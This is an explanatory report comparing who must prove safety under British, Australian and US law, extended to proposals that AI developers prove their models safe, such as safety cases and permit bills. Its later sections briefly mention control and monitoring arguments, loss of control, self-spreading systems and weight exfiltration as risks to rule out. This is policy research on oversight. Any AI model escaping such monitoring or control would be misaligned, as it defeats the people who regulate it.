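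Stewart expected the argument over the 1974 Act to end, at least for a time, but he thought the newer British regulations that implemented European directives were still open to challenge. He suggested that under those regulations an employer might be presumed liable merely because a risk appeared, unless it proved that it could not reasonably have avoided the risk. Eurofound's *European Court ruling on employers' duty regarding health and safety* (2007) reports that Walter Cerfeda of the European Trade Union Confederation feared the Commission's loss would encourage governments that wanted to cut back workers' rights.

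### A qualified duty and an absolute one

The practical difference between an absolute duty and a qualified one may have been small, though the two sides argued over it for almost ten years. In its press release, HSE observed that some other countries write their safety laws in absolute terms and leave their courts to apply them flexibly. British law puts the flexibility in the statute. According to Stewart, Ireland kept the words "reasonably practicable" but redefined them in 2005 to match the force majeure exception, apparently with the Commission's approval.

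Stewart also called the clause "practically speaking a non-issue" in prosecutions under section 2, because the defence hardly ever worked. This was a practitioner's impression, not a count of cases. Steven Kay, of the union that represented HSE's inspectors, similarly told ETUI-REHS that the wording had never limited inspectors' ability to act against an employer. He said the real obstacle was a shortage of inspectors.

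The same article also cites contrary evidence from a 1992 comparison of how six countries controlled styrene, a hazardous chemical. The study found that British inspectors could not press companies to spend more than 10 to 20% of what Italian or Scandinavian companies spent. It attributed this partly to the difficulty of arguing about reasonable practicability in court, but also to the inspectors' lack of specialist training and the absence of a national assessment of the danger, so it can't show how much of the gap was due to the clause.

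The two kinds of duty give different results when a guard for the machine costs far more than its benefit. With a disproportion factor of 3, the employer had to buy the £50,000 guard, so if a worker is hurt because it didn't, it is liable under either duty. If the guard instead costs £500,000, that is 22 times its benefit and well above even a factor of 10, so under British law the employer may leave the machine unguarded. Under Mengozzi's test it would have to fit the guard, because it is technically able to. On the Commission's reading it would be liable for any injury, because the danger was known and within its control.

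The British duty was stricter than the Commission's approach in one respect. The Commission concentrated on who should be responsible after an accident, whereas a British employer commits an offence by exposing workers to the risk, even if nobody is hurt.

The effect of a similar duty, whether for AI developers or anyone else, depends heavily on who must prove the qualification. If the employer must prove it, the qualification helps only employers who can show that they fall within it, and an employer with inconclusive evidence is no better off than under an absolute duty. If the prosecutor must disprove it, the qualification also protects every employer whose risks are too uncertain to measure.

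## Why does Australia keep the same duty but make the prosecutor prove it?

Two Australian states once made employers prove that they could not reasonably have done more, as Britain does. The other states and territories held employers to nearly the same standard but made the prosecutor prove that they had not met it. When Australian governments agreed on a model law in 2011, they kept the standard and put the whole burden of proof on the prosecutor.

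In 2008, Australia had nine main workplace safety Acts, one for each of the six states, the two territories and the federal government. Stewart-Crompton, Mayman and Sherriff (2008) compared them in *National Review into Model Occupational Health and Safety Laws* for ministers who wanted a uniform law. Only New South Wales and Queensland reversed the burden of proof. Queensland's Act used "reasonable precautions" instead of "reasonably practicable", but the reviewers considered the two phrases effectively similar.

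### An absolute duty with a defence

The High Court of Australia's *Kirk v Industrial Relations Commission of New South Wales* (2010) describes how New South Wales placed the burden of proof on employers. The state's Occupational Health and Safety Act 1983 required every employer to "ensure the health, safety and welfare at work" of its employees, without qualification. Under section 53, an employer had a defence if it proved, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to comply, or that the offence was due to causes beyond its control that it could not practicably have provided against.

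Most other states wrote the qualification into the duty. In Chugg v Pacific Dunlop (1990), a Victorian case, Australia's highest court, the High Court, decided that the prosecution must prove what was practicable when the qualification is part of the duty. In Nimmo, the House of Lords had considered a statute that also didn't specify who had the burden of proof, and put it on the employer.

The Chugg judges, whom Stewart-Crompton and colleagues quote, accepted that an employer knows more about its own workplace, including what a safeguard would cost and whether it would suit the site. But they thought an inspector would often know more about how severe a hazard was across an industry and what remedies existed. They added that many cases depend on common sense. Once the prosecutor identifies a way to remove an obvious danger, a court may infer that the employer should have used it, and the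 inference grows stronger if the employer offers no evidence about cost.

### Kirk: a charge that named no precaution

Graeme Kirk was a director of a company that owned a farm near Picton, New South Wales. He had no farming experience and was in poor health, so he left the farm to an experienced manager, Graham Palmer. In March 2001 Palmer was taking three lengths of steel to fencing contractors on an all-terrain vehicle, which the company had bought on his recommendation. A road led to the contractors, but for reasons nobody knew, Palmer left it and drove down a steep hillside. The vehicle overturned and killed him.

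The state's safety regulator, WorkCover, prosecuted the company and Kirk. The 1983 Act made a director guilty of the company's offence unless he proved that he could not influence the company's conduct or had used all due diligence to prevent the offence.

The company was charged with failing to provide safe systems of work, and the necessary information, instruction and training, for using the vehicle. The charges largely repeated the Act's wording, without specifying what was wrong with the existing system or what Palmer needed to be told. The Industrial Court of New South Wales still convicted both defendants, holding that a prosecutor did not have to identify a particular measure the employer should have taken.

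The High Court quashed the convictions in February 2010. It reasoned that an employer commits the offence by failing to take a particular measure, so the charge has to identify that measure. Without that detail, Kirk and his company "could not have known what measures they were required to prove" were impracticable. The Industrial Court had in effect made the company show that it could not have eliminated any possible risk of using the vehicle. The trial judge had also let the prosecutor call Kirk as a witness, which the rules of evidence did not allow.

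The reverse burden remained, so an employer still had to prove that the measure named in the charge was not reasonably practicable. A commentary published by APO, an Australian policy library, called this "a difficult but not impossible task" if the charge was narrow enough. For the unguarded machine, the charge would have to name the guard, and the employer could then try to prove that the guard cost too much, without having to rule out every other way of making the machine safer.

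British defendants have less protection, because under Chargot prosecutors do not have to prove specific failings. The two courts were interpreting different statutes, but the comparison shows that how heavy a reverse burden is depends partly on how precisely the prosecutor has to define what the accused must disprove.

### Why the review chose the prosecutor

Stewart-Crompton and colleagues heard strong views on both sides. Unions wanted employers to bear the burden of proof, and almost all the employers and industry groups that took a position disagreed. Three state governments wanted the prosecutor to bear it, Queensland's defended its own reverse burden, and the other five governments had no stated view. Two recent reviews in New South Wales had reached opposite conclusions. The later one, in 2007, would have kept the reverse burden but removed the Act's only prison sentence.

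The main argument for a reverse burden came from a 1995 report by the Industry Commission, a federal advisory body. It thought that employers should prove what was practicable because they knew more than anyone else about the costs and benefits of the alternatives. The 2008 review accepted that this argument had "some force" but gave four reasons for deciding the other way:

- Prosecutors normally have to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt.
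- Reverse burdens do not usually accompany heavy penalties or imprisonment, and the review was recommending larger fines and more use of prison sentences.
- Regulators would have strong powers to investigate. The review suggested that if employers had to prove their case as well, fairness might require weaker powers.
- The burden may shift in practice anyway. As the judges in Chugg had observed, an employer that offers no answer to a strong prosecution case is likely to lose.

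The second and third reasons closely resemble arguments that failed in R v AH Ltd. However, the English judges had to decide whether Parliament's choice was disproportionate, or whether an earlier decision bound them, while the Australian review could recommend whichever rule it thought best. Its conclusion therefore does not imply that the English courts were wrong.

The fourth reason is weaker than the others, because if the burden makes little practical difference, employers lose little by bearing it. According to the review, the difference would often be small but was "not insubstantial". The burden matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced, as with the two estimates of the machine's danger. An Australian court would then have to acquit the employer.

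The review separately recommended putting the words "reasonably practicable" in the duty itself, because an employer who read an apparently unlimited duty might think it unachievable and stop trying to comply. It recognised that their placement did not settle who had to prove what, as Britain's section 40 shows.

Some unions objected that the qualification would weaken the duty. The review replied that the European Court of Justice had found the British wording compatible with European law, but this overstates the judgment, much as HSE did.

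### Section 18 of the model Act

A model Act has no legal force until a parliament adopts it. New South Wales and Queensland adopted the model Work Health and Safety Act, which ended their reverse burdens. Victoria kept its own 2004 Act.

The model Act defines "reasonably practicable" in section 18, which closely follows a draft in the 2008 review. The draft describes what a duty holder could reasonably have done at the time, after weighing all relevant matters, including:

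- how likely the hazard or risk is to cause harm;
- how serious the harm could be;
- what the duty holder knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the danger and how to reduce it;
- whether suitable ways of reducing it are available;
- what they would cost, including whether the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the harm and the risk.

Under section 18, the duty holder must assess the risk and the available ways of reducing it before considering cost.

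The review based its list on Victoria's Act, which mentions cost but not gross disproportion, and added that phrase from Edwards. HSE uses gross disproportion as its test for leaving out a safeguard. In the Australian definition, it is one consideration within one factor, and the text does not expressly say that a smaller disproportion can never excuse an employer. The review still described the standard as high, and said a duty holder could escape it only where a measure was impossible or clearly unreasonable.

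The model Act's central duty is to ensure safety "so far as is reasonably practicable", as the law firm Bartier Perry's *Work health and safety* notes. The Act has no equivalent of section 40 for this duty, so a failure to do what was reasonably practicable is an element of the offence, which the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt. For most breaches, it need not prove that the employer intended to break the law or knew it was doing so. The review reserved questions about state of mind for the most serious offences, such as those involving recklessness.

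### Baiada: a possible step may not be a reasonable one

The High Court of Australia's decision in *Baiada Poultry Pty Ltd v The Queen* (2012) shows how hard this can be to prove. Baiada, a chicken processor in Victoria, used one contractor to catch and crate chickens at a farm in December 2005 and another to drive them to its plant. A chicken catcher without a forklift licence was loading crates onto the truck when a stack got stuck, and he asked the driver, Mario Azzopardi, for help. Another stack fell and killed Azzopardi.

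The prosecution alleged that Baiada should have kept people away from the forklift, told drivers to stay in their vehicles and made sure that a trained person operated the forklift. Baiada called no witnesses. Its lawyers argued that the company did not control the forklift and that it could rely on experienced contractors to do work it could not do itself. The jury convicted the company in 2009, and the court fined it A$100,000, according to the High Court of Australia's *Appellant's Chronology*.

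The trial judge had not told the jurors that the prosecution had to prove hiring these contractors was not enough. Victoria's Court of Appeal agreed that this was a mistake but upheld the conviction by two to one. The majority thought the danger was obvious, the precautions were common sense and safety instructions would have cost very little.

The High Court overturned the conviction and ordered a new trial. It accepted that Baiada had a contractual right to give its contractors safety instructions, but this showed only that giving them was possible. The jury also had to decide whether Baiada's duty required it to instruct apparently skilled contractors, check that they obeyed, make them obey or do something else. The appeal judges had not considered how Baiada would check, what the checks would cost or how likely an accident was. A jury could have convicted Baiada on the evidence, but did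 not have to.

To convict the employer who owned the unguarded machine, an Australian prosecutor would therefore have to satisfy the jury beyond reasonable doubt that the employer could reasonably have been expected to fit a guard, given the risk and the price. Proving that a suitable guard was on sale would not be enough.

Baiada was decided under Victoria's Act, but lawyers soon applied it more widely. Mondaq's *Can you trust your independent contractor with Work Health and Safety obligations?* treated it as guidance on the uniform laws. The case is less helpful on gross disproportion because the Victorian definition does not use that term.

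### Evidence on prosecutions and injuries

The 2008 review looked for evidence that a reverse burden made workplaces safer and found nothing substantive. It could not tell whether employers in New South Wales and Queensland complied better than those elsewhere. Death and injury rates had improved in both states, but the review noted that other jurisdictions had arguably improved more. It considered the national statistics too unreliable to show the effect of any single legal provision.

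Comparing New South Wales before and after the reform would not isolate the effect of the burden of proof either. The review's package also included higher penalties, duties to a wider range of workers and a new duty on company officers to exercise due diligence. After Kirk, the state's prosecutors already had to draft more precise charges. If convictions fell after 2011, any of these changes might be responsible, and the fall would not by itself mean that more workers were getting hurt. Victoria would be a useful comparison because its prosecutors bore the burden throughout and it never adopted the model Act, though its industries and enforcement may have changed in other ways.

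### New South Wales regulates AI at work

New South Wales has since extended its version of the model Act to AI in the workplace. Its parliament passed the Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill on 12 February 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *New South Wales government passes nation-first work health and safety obligations* (Rose, 2026). The law defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform".

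The new duty falls on a "person conducting a business or undertaking", the model Act's broad replacement for "employer". OHS Reps' *NSW Passes Digital Work Systems Act 2026* reports that this person must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that digital work systems do not put workers' health and safety at risk. The risks include excessive workloads, surveillance and discriminatory decisions, according to the Law Society Journal's *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW*. Because "reasonably practicable" is again part of the duty, the prosecutor will probably have to prove that the business could reasonably have done more.

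The duty did not take effect when the Act received assent on 18 February. Only three provisions began that day, all about guidelines for a new power of entry, according to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*. *Australia's first specific safety laws*, by the law firm Ashurst, explains that the Act widens permit holders' rights to enter workplaces over safety matters.

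SafeWork NSW describes the Act as dealing with risks from businesses' use of these systems. An AI developer that used one to allocate work to its own staff would therefore owe them the duty, like any other business. It would not seem to owe the new duty to a customer's workers merely because it built the model the customer used. The older duties on designers and suppliers might cover some developers, but they apply to "plant", meaning machinery and equipment, and it is not obvious that an AI model qualifies.

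## Why must US agencies usually prove the risk before they can regulate it?

The British and Australian disputes concern who must prove that an employer broke a safety duty. In the United States, much of the argument takes place earlier, when a regulator tries to write a specific rule. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the Secretary of Labor can set binding national workplace standards, and does so through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). If an industry challenges a new standard in court, OSHA has to show that workers need it.

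Under the Supreme Court's Benzene decision, OSHA must prove a significant risk before it can set a standard. Under the later Cotton Dust decision, it doesn't also have to prove that reducing the risk is worth the cost. An American standard for a toxic substance can therefore demand more of employers than the British gross disproportion test does, but only after OSHA has proved that the risk is significant.

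### Benzene: a limit without a proven risk

The 1970 Act defines a standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe employment. For toxic materials, section 6(b)(5) also requires OSHA to choose the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material harm to their health, even after a working lifetime of exposure.

Benzene is a liquid used to make motor fuels, solvents and pesticides. In 1971, OSHA adopted an existing voluntary limit of 10 parts of benzene per million parts of air (10 ppm). Over the next few years, studies confirmed that workers who breathed much higher concentrations were more likely to develop leukaemia, and in 1978 OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm.

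OSHA had a general policy for substances that cause cancer. Unless someone clearly proved that a certain level was safe, it assumed that every level carried some risk, and it set the limit as low as industry could manage. When it consulted on the new limit, it therefore asked whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible level, not whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

The evidence on that point was thin. A Dow Chemical study found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would have been expected. The three had apparently never been exposed to more than 2 to 9 ppm of benzene. But Dow's researchers did not treat this as proof, because the men had probably worked with other carcinogens and no leukaemia deaths had been found among workers with far higher exposure. An industry witness calculated that the new limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA replied that the data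 were too poor for such a calculation.

OSHA estimated that industry would have to invest about $266 million, spend up to $205 million in the first year and then spend $34 million a year to reduce the exposure of about 35,000 workers. If the witness was right, the annual spending alone came to roughly $100 million for each death prevented. A British employer with that evidence would have had a good chance of proving gross disproportion. But OSHA considered cost relevant only if it threatened the viability of the affected industries.

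A federal appeals court struck down the limit, and the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the plurality opinion, which had the most support among the winning justices but not a majority of the Court.

Stevens reasoned that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people drive cars and breathe city air without thinking either unsafe. Before OSHA could issue a standard, it had to find that workplaces posed a significant risk that a change in practices could reduce. Stevens rejected OSHA's argument that industry should have to prove some level was safe because nobody could measure the risk precisely. OSHA had to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 ppm presented a significant risk. Whoever proposes a rule normally bears the burden of proof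 in administrative proceedings. Congress had shifted that burden in some other laws on toxic substances, but not in the law OSHA was applying.

Stevens also worried about how far OSHA's policy might reach. A government list included 2,415 potential workplace carcinogens, and the policy could have imposed enormous costs for each one with little or no visible benefit. He would not assume, without "a clear mandate", that Congress had granted such power.

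### How large is a significant risk?

Stevens wrote that if a drink of chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk clearly could not be significant. But if regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, he wrote, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act. The second risk is a million times larger, and he left OSHA to decide where to draw the line between the two. He said the test was not "a mathematical straitjacket" and acknowledged that deciding what counts as significant is largely a matter of policy.

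OSHA did not need scientific certainty either. The Act allowed it to use the "best available evidence", and it could make cautious assumptions if a body of reputable scientific thought supported them.

The industry witness's figure of two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers is a yearly risk of 1 in 90,000, or 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. That is not far from Stevens's example of a risk worth regulating. The figure was an upper estimate, but it suggests that OSHA might have been able to justify a lower limit if it had tried to estimate the risk and explain why it was significant. Stevens said the Court was not deciding what findings the evidence could support. OSHA did set the limit at 1 ppm in 1987, nine years after its first attempt.

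### A divided court

Only two other judges joined the passage that placed the burden on OSHA. Justice Powell joined most of the rest, including the conclusion that OSHA had exceeded its power by making industry prove a safe level. But he thought OSHA could rely on expert opinion where there was no reasonable way to measure a risk, and could base its findings partly on properly adopted general policies. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's official summary of the case, he also thought a standard was invalid if it required spending "wholly disproportionate" to the expected benefits, a phrase close to the one in Edwards.

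Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote for a different reason. He believed Congress had avoided a basic choice between lives and money and unconstitutionally handed it to the Secretary of Labor. A law journal comment, *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, described the result as "lengthy and confusing" and a major setback for OSHA.

Justice Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, argued that scientists could establish that benzene was dangerous at low levels without being able to establish how dangerous. Future research might show that the risk was considerable, but OSHA could be powerless until then. He said the plurality had placed "the burden of medical uncertainty squarely on the shoulders of the American worker".

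Stevens replied that OSHA would not have to wait for people to die. It could extrapolate from the evidence it had and require monitoring and medical tests at exposures below the legal limit, which would show whether the limit should be lower. This is a fairly good answer for benzene, because deaths at high exposures gave scientists something to extrapolate from. Marshall's objection is harder to meet when the feared harm has never happened at any level.

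### Cotton Dust: what "feasible" means

Breathing cotton dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung disease, which can permanently disable textile workers. At least 35,000 current and former American mill workers, about one in 12, had its most disabling form. In 1978, OSHA set limits on cotton dust, including 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air for making yarn.

For cotton dust, OSHA had the kind of evidence it lacked for benzene. It relied on a study that related dust concentration to the number of workers who fell ill. At 500 micrograms, the limit the industry preferred for yarn, about 25% of workers would have at least the mildest grade of byssinosis, compared with about 13% at 200 micrograms. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court majority found it "difficult to imagine what else the agency could do" to comply with the Court's benzene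 decision.

The industry mainly argued that OSHA also had to show a reasonable relationship between the benefits and the cost, which OSHA estimated at $656.5 million. The Court rejected this argument five to three. Justice Brennan relied on dictionary definitions to conclude that "feasible" means "capable of being done". He reasoned that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it wrote section 6(b)(5), and had put workers' health first, limited only by what could be achieved. OSHA would be disobeying the Act if it struck a different balance.

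Brennan pointed out that when Congress wants an agency to compare costs and benefits, it writes that into the law. The Flood Control Act of 1936 supports projects whose benefits exceed their estimated costs. A 1978 law on offshore drilling requires the safest economically feasible technology, except where the extra benefits are "clearly insufficient" to justify the extra costs. That exception resembles the gross disproportion test, since it would not seem to apply when costs only slightly exceed benefits.

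Feasibility still limits how strict a standard can be. Unions had asked for a dust limit of 100 micrograms, but OSHA refused because the industry lacked the technology to meet it. OSHA set a looser limit of 750 micrograms for weaving, partly because dust controls there might not work "even with massive expenditures".

The unguarded machine shows how the American and British tests differ. Suppose section 6(b)(5) covered machine guards, which it does not. Each worker's risk of death was 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 1 in 1,000 over the machine's remaining ten years, so a regulator could plausibly call the risk significant. It could then require the £500,000 guard that British law does not require, provided that the industry could install such guards and survive the cost. But if the regulator could not show that the risk was significant, it could not require even the £50,000 guard that British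 law does.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

Benzene and Cotton Dust concern rulemaking, in which an agency sets a standard for a whole industry. OSHA then enforces the standard by citing individual firms for violations, and a firm can challenge its citation before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent tribunal.

The general rule that Stevens cited places the burden of proof on whoever seeks "a rule or order", so OSHA normally also has to prove its case when it accuses a firm of breaking a limit. But it has less to prove then than when it sets the limit. With a valid 1 ppm limit, OSHA would need evidence that the firm had exceeded it, and would not have to show again for each firm that benzene causes leukaemia, which is the hardest scientific question.

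The Act also imposes a general duty on employers to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA can enforce this duty where no specific standard applies, but it must then prove the danger itself as part of its case against the individual employer. The Act has no equivalent of section 40 to shift that burden to the employer.

The cost to the firm can come up again at this stage. In 1976, the Commission ruled that deciding whether safety controls were economically feasible meant weighing their costs and benefits, reasoning that money spent on one hazard is not available for another. In OSHRC's *Sun Ship Inc* (1982), it recognised that the Supreme Court had since read "feasible" in section 6(b)(5) to rule out such weighing.

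### When the applicant must prove safety

Congress has reversed the usual burden for some products, including new medicines. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section bars anyone from putting a new drug on the interstate market unless an approved application is in effect. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* requires the application to contain full reports of the investigations into whether the drug is safe and effective. Because the sale is unlawful until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the drug, the FDA can stop it without first finding a danger.

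The burden continues after approval. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, as reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), requires the government to withdraw approval if tests or experience show that a drug is unsafe, or if new evidence reveals that it "is not shown to be safe". Under the second ground, doubt about a drug's safety is enough. OSHA had tried to act on similar doubt about benzene, but its statute had no such wording.

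USV Pharmaceutical, which sold products containing a citrus extract, lost its approvals under a similar rule on effectiveness. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted in 1973 that the company had submitted no "adequate and well controlled investigations" to support its claims, and that the FDA had withdrawn the approvals without having to run its own trials. USV argued that its drugs were exempt because they had been on sale before Congress tightened the law in 1962.

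Companies have a strong reason to fight over who is covered. In *Rutherford v. United States* (1976), a U.S. Court of Appeals case, the parties disputed whether Laetrile, a supposed cancer treatment, was a "new drug". The court observed that the FDA was anxious to classify it as one so that the approval procedure would apply.

Congress reached a similar result for animal medicines by using a presumption. Under the U.S. Code's *New animal drugs* section, a new animal drug is to "be deemed unsafe" for any particular use unless it meets the statute's conditions, mainly approval.

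Pesticides are the other main example. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act generally prohibits selling a pesticide that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has not registered. In a case that Stevens cited in Benzene, a federal appeals court rejected the argument that the EPA had to prove a pesticide unsafe before suspending a manufacturer's registration. The court held that Congress had deliberately shifted the ordinary burden of proof and that manufacturers had to establish that their products remained safe.

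The pesticide law also shows that a law can reverse the burden of proof without requiring absolute safety. Its test is whether a pesticide would have "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", which it defines by reference to economic and social costs and benefits. A manufacturer must satisfy the EPA, but it can do so with a product that carries some risk if the benefits are large enough.

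### What an AI regulator would have to prove

If Congress told an agency to issue standards "reasonably necessary" to protect the public from dangerous AI, and did not mention the burden of proof, the agency would probably have to establish a significant risk before it could require anything. This is an inference from Benzene, which interpreted a single workplace safety statute, and a court might read another statute differently. But the plurality reasoned that whoever proposes a rule ordinarily bears the burden of proof, and it was reluctant to infer that Congress had granted sweeping power over industry. Both reasons would apply to AI at least as well as to benzene.

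An agency regulating frontier AI would often have weaker evidence than OSHA had for benzene, let alone cotton dust. OSHA could count people with leukaemia and brown lung disease. The most extreme harms that people fear from AI have no past cases to count and no equivalent of a measured dose. The agency could rely on cautious assumptions that reputable experts support, but it would have to defend them against other experts who called the risk negligible.

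Stevens's examples also give little guidance on rare disasters. If there were a one-in-a-million chance each year that an AI system would cause a catastrophe killing 100 million people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, about 300 times the benzene witness's estimate. But the average risk to each of the world's 8 billion people would be only 1 in 80 million a year, about 900 times smaller than the benzene workers' risk. An agency that had to show that the risk was significant would need to explain which of these numbers mattered, and a court would look for the answer in the statute.

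An agency could not safely avoid the problem by creating its own presumption, for example that any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise. That would closely resemble the cancer policy that OSHA failed to defend in court. Powell's opinion suggests that a general policy might supply part of the proof, but not all of it, if the agency adopted the policy properly and had evidence for it.

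Proposals for an FDA-like AI regulator would make developers prove safety before release, but Congress would need to write that requirement into law. Judging by the drug laws, the statute would need to ban release without approval, require the applicant to supply the evidence, and instruct the regulator to refuse or withdraw approval when that evidence falls short. Congress would also have to specify which models the ban covered and whether it applied to those already on the market.

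### What Loper Bright changes

Until 2024, courts sometimes had to accept an agency's "permissible" interpretation of an unclear statute even if they would have read it differently, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) explains. That ruling overturned this doctrine, named after the Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, by six votes to two. Judges must now use their independent judgement and may not defer to an agency simply because a statute is ambiguous, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

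Loper Bright does not change who has to prove that a risk exists. Benzene was decided four years before Chevron, and the plurality refused to defer to OSHA's reading of its statute. But Loper Bright removes an argument that an AI regulator might have used to put the burden on developers. Under Chevron, a court might have accepted the regulator's reading of an ambiguous law if that reading was reasonable. The regulator would now have to persuade the court that its reading was the best one.

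Agencies keep some room to make decisions. Under the *Loper Bright* opinion, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Supreme Court Overrules Chevron*, judges may still seek help from an agency's interpretation, and the best reading of a statute may be that Congress gave the agency discretion. CAELP's *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) notes that such grants remain lawful, though courts must enforce their limits. Congress could therefore expressly authorise a regulator to decide what level of AI risk is significant, or what evidence a developer must provide.

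Critics of the decision expect judges to take over choices that agencies used to make. A summary by the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2024) quotes the view that the Court has given itself power "to make a lot of policy calls". It also includes Andy Mergen's warning about instability for industries that depend on clear signals from regulators. For an AI law, the danger is greatest if Congress doesn't say who bears the burden of proof. Developers and the regulator could then spend years in court settling which of them must prove what.

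## Who has proposed that AI developers must prove their systems safe?

By 2023, small independent teams had begun testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Some people in the field assumed that a company could release its model if the testers found nothing wrong. Under that assumption, the testers had to demonstrate a danger for it to count, much as OSHA did after Benzene.

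Other people concerned with AI safety argued that year for the opposite rule, under which a developer would have to show beyond reasonable doubt that its model was safe. A government body, or one the government had approved, would review the evidence. They gave the FDA as an example. Section 40 sets a lower standard of proof for employers.

Researchers and campaigners have since worked out the idea in more detail. Most would make a developer prove that its system's risk is below a set level, rather than that the developer could not reasonably have done more.

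### Safety cases

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, backed requiring developers to prove their systems safe. They and their colleagues did so in a paper that circulated in 2023 and appeared in *Science* in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They argued that nobody could treat the coming frontier systems as "safe unless proven unsafe". Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, and governments may be too slow to acquire the expertise to check these systems, whereas developers already know their own systems in depth.

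A developer would have to show in a safety case that its plans kept risks within acceptable limits. Governments would set those limits, run their own tests, and have experts and outside auditors examine the safety case. A developer would be liable if its claims turned out to be false. For exceptionally capable systems, governments should also be ready to halt development or deployment until adequate protections exist.

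*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what a safety case might contain. The developer would have to show that its systems have an acceptably low probability of causing a catastrophe during a fixed period of use. The paper gives 0.1% as an example and suggests lower limits for worse catastrophes.

The developer first describes everything it wants to deploy, including the models, the surrounding software and the people who oversee them. It then specifies the terrible outcomes it wants to rule out, such as the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) leaving the company's servers. After justifying its assumptions about how people will use the system, it argues that the system's parts are unlikely to cause these outcomes, alone or together.

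It can draw on four kinds of argument:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe even if nobody restricted it.
- **Control:** the system might be able to cause one, but monitoring and other restrictions prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause one but reliably behaves as its developer intends.
- **Deference:** an AI adviser with better judgement than human experts vouches for the system.

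Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as their systems became more powerful. Inability is the easiest argument to make. A team works out how someone could use the model to cause harm, designs safe substitute tasks that require the same skills, and checks that the model fails them even after training on examples of how to do them. But a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably pass some of those tests. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could provide and how well they would work for very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

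They also worried that a developer's safety case might omit a serious danger without the evaluators noticing. They therefore proposed that independent experts write an opposing "risk case" and that the evaluators, who might be a regulator or an industry committee, consider both. Auditors would keep checking after release, and the system would lose its certification if new evidence undermined the safety case. This resembles the FDA's power to withdraw a drug that "is not shown to be safe".

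### A bill with permits

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, announced a draft bill that would put the burden of proving safety on developers and create a new federal agency for frontier AI (*Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The blogger thezvi (2024) went through the bill section by section in *RTFB*.

On that reading, the bill sorted AI systems into tiers. The developer of a "high-concern" system would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, the model weights and the deployment. Three of the agency's "AI judges", chosen at random, would decide each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. Applicants could appeal to a board and then to the courts.

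The panel would score each application and could take the applicant's reputation into account. For deployment, it would consider evidence that the system was "robustly aligned", meaning that it reliably behaved as intended, along with the developer's plans to monitor it and shut it down. It would also consider whether the system could help people make biological weapons or spread on its own. The bill let the agency set the pass mark, and thezvi objected that a developer could spend heavily on a system without knowing what it would take to get permission to release it.

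A developer that trained a system after the agency had refused a permit would commit a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison, but prosecutors would have to prove that it had knowingly broken the rules. The bill put the burden of proof on the developer when it applied for a permit and on the government when it prosecuted. Under Section 40, by contrast, most employers need no permission to operate but must prove that they did everything reasonably practicable if they are prosecuted.

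The group published a narrower bill a year later, which exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training. Independent auditors would have to certify that a system had sufficient safeguards to prevent catastrophic outcomes. A federal office would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before granting a deployment permit (Center for AI Policy, 2025). The earlier bill had required approval only from the government.

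The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had made a similar recommendation to Congress in June 2024. It wanted licensing for the most advanced general-purpose systems, with developers bearing the burden of proving a system's "suitability for release". Government or government-accredited auditors would have authority to prohibit a release.

### Affirmative safety

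The most explicit numbers come from Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*. They would require the developer of a high-risk system to show a regulator that its activities keep each type of risk below a threshold, before it develops or deploys the system. The regulator would choose both the types of risk and the thresholds. The paper offers these examples:

| Risk | Highest acceptable probability |
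|---|---|
| Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, other major threats to national security | 1 in 100,000 |
| Misinformation, widespread discrimination | 1 in 10,000 |
| Economic shock, extreme concentration of power | 1 in 1,000 |

Wasil and colleagues stress that their figures are only illustrative. They also give no time period, so the total risk depends heavily on how the figures are applied. If 1 in 100,000 applied to each new model and the industry released 50 a year, the combined risk could reach about 1 in 2,000 a year. The 0.1% in *Safety Cases* is 100 times looser than the strictest of these figures, although Joshua Clymer and David Krueger worked on both papers. Krueger was also one of Bengio's co-authors, so these proposals agree partly because they share authors.

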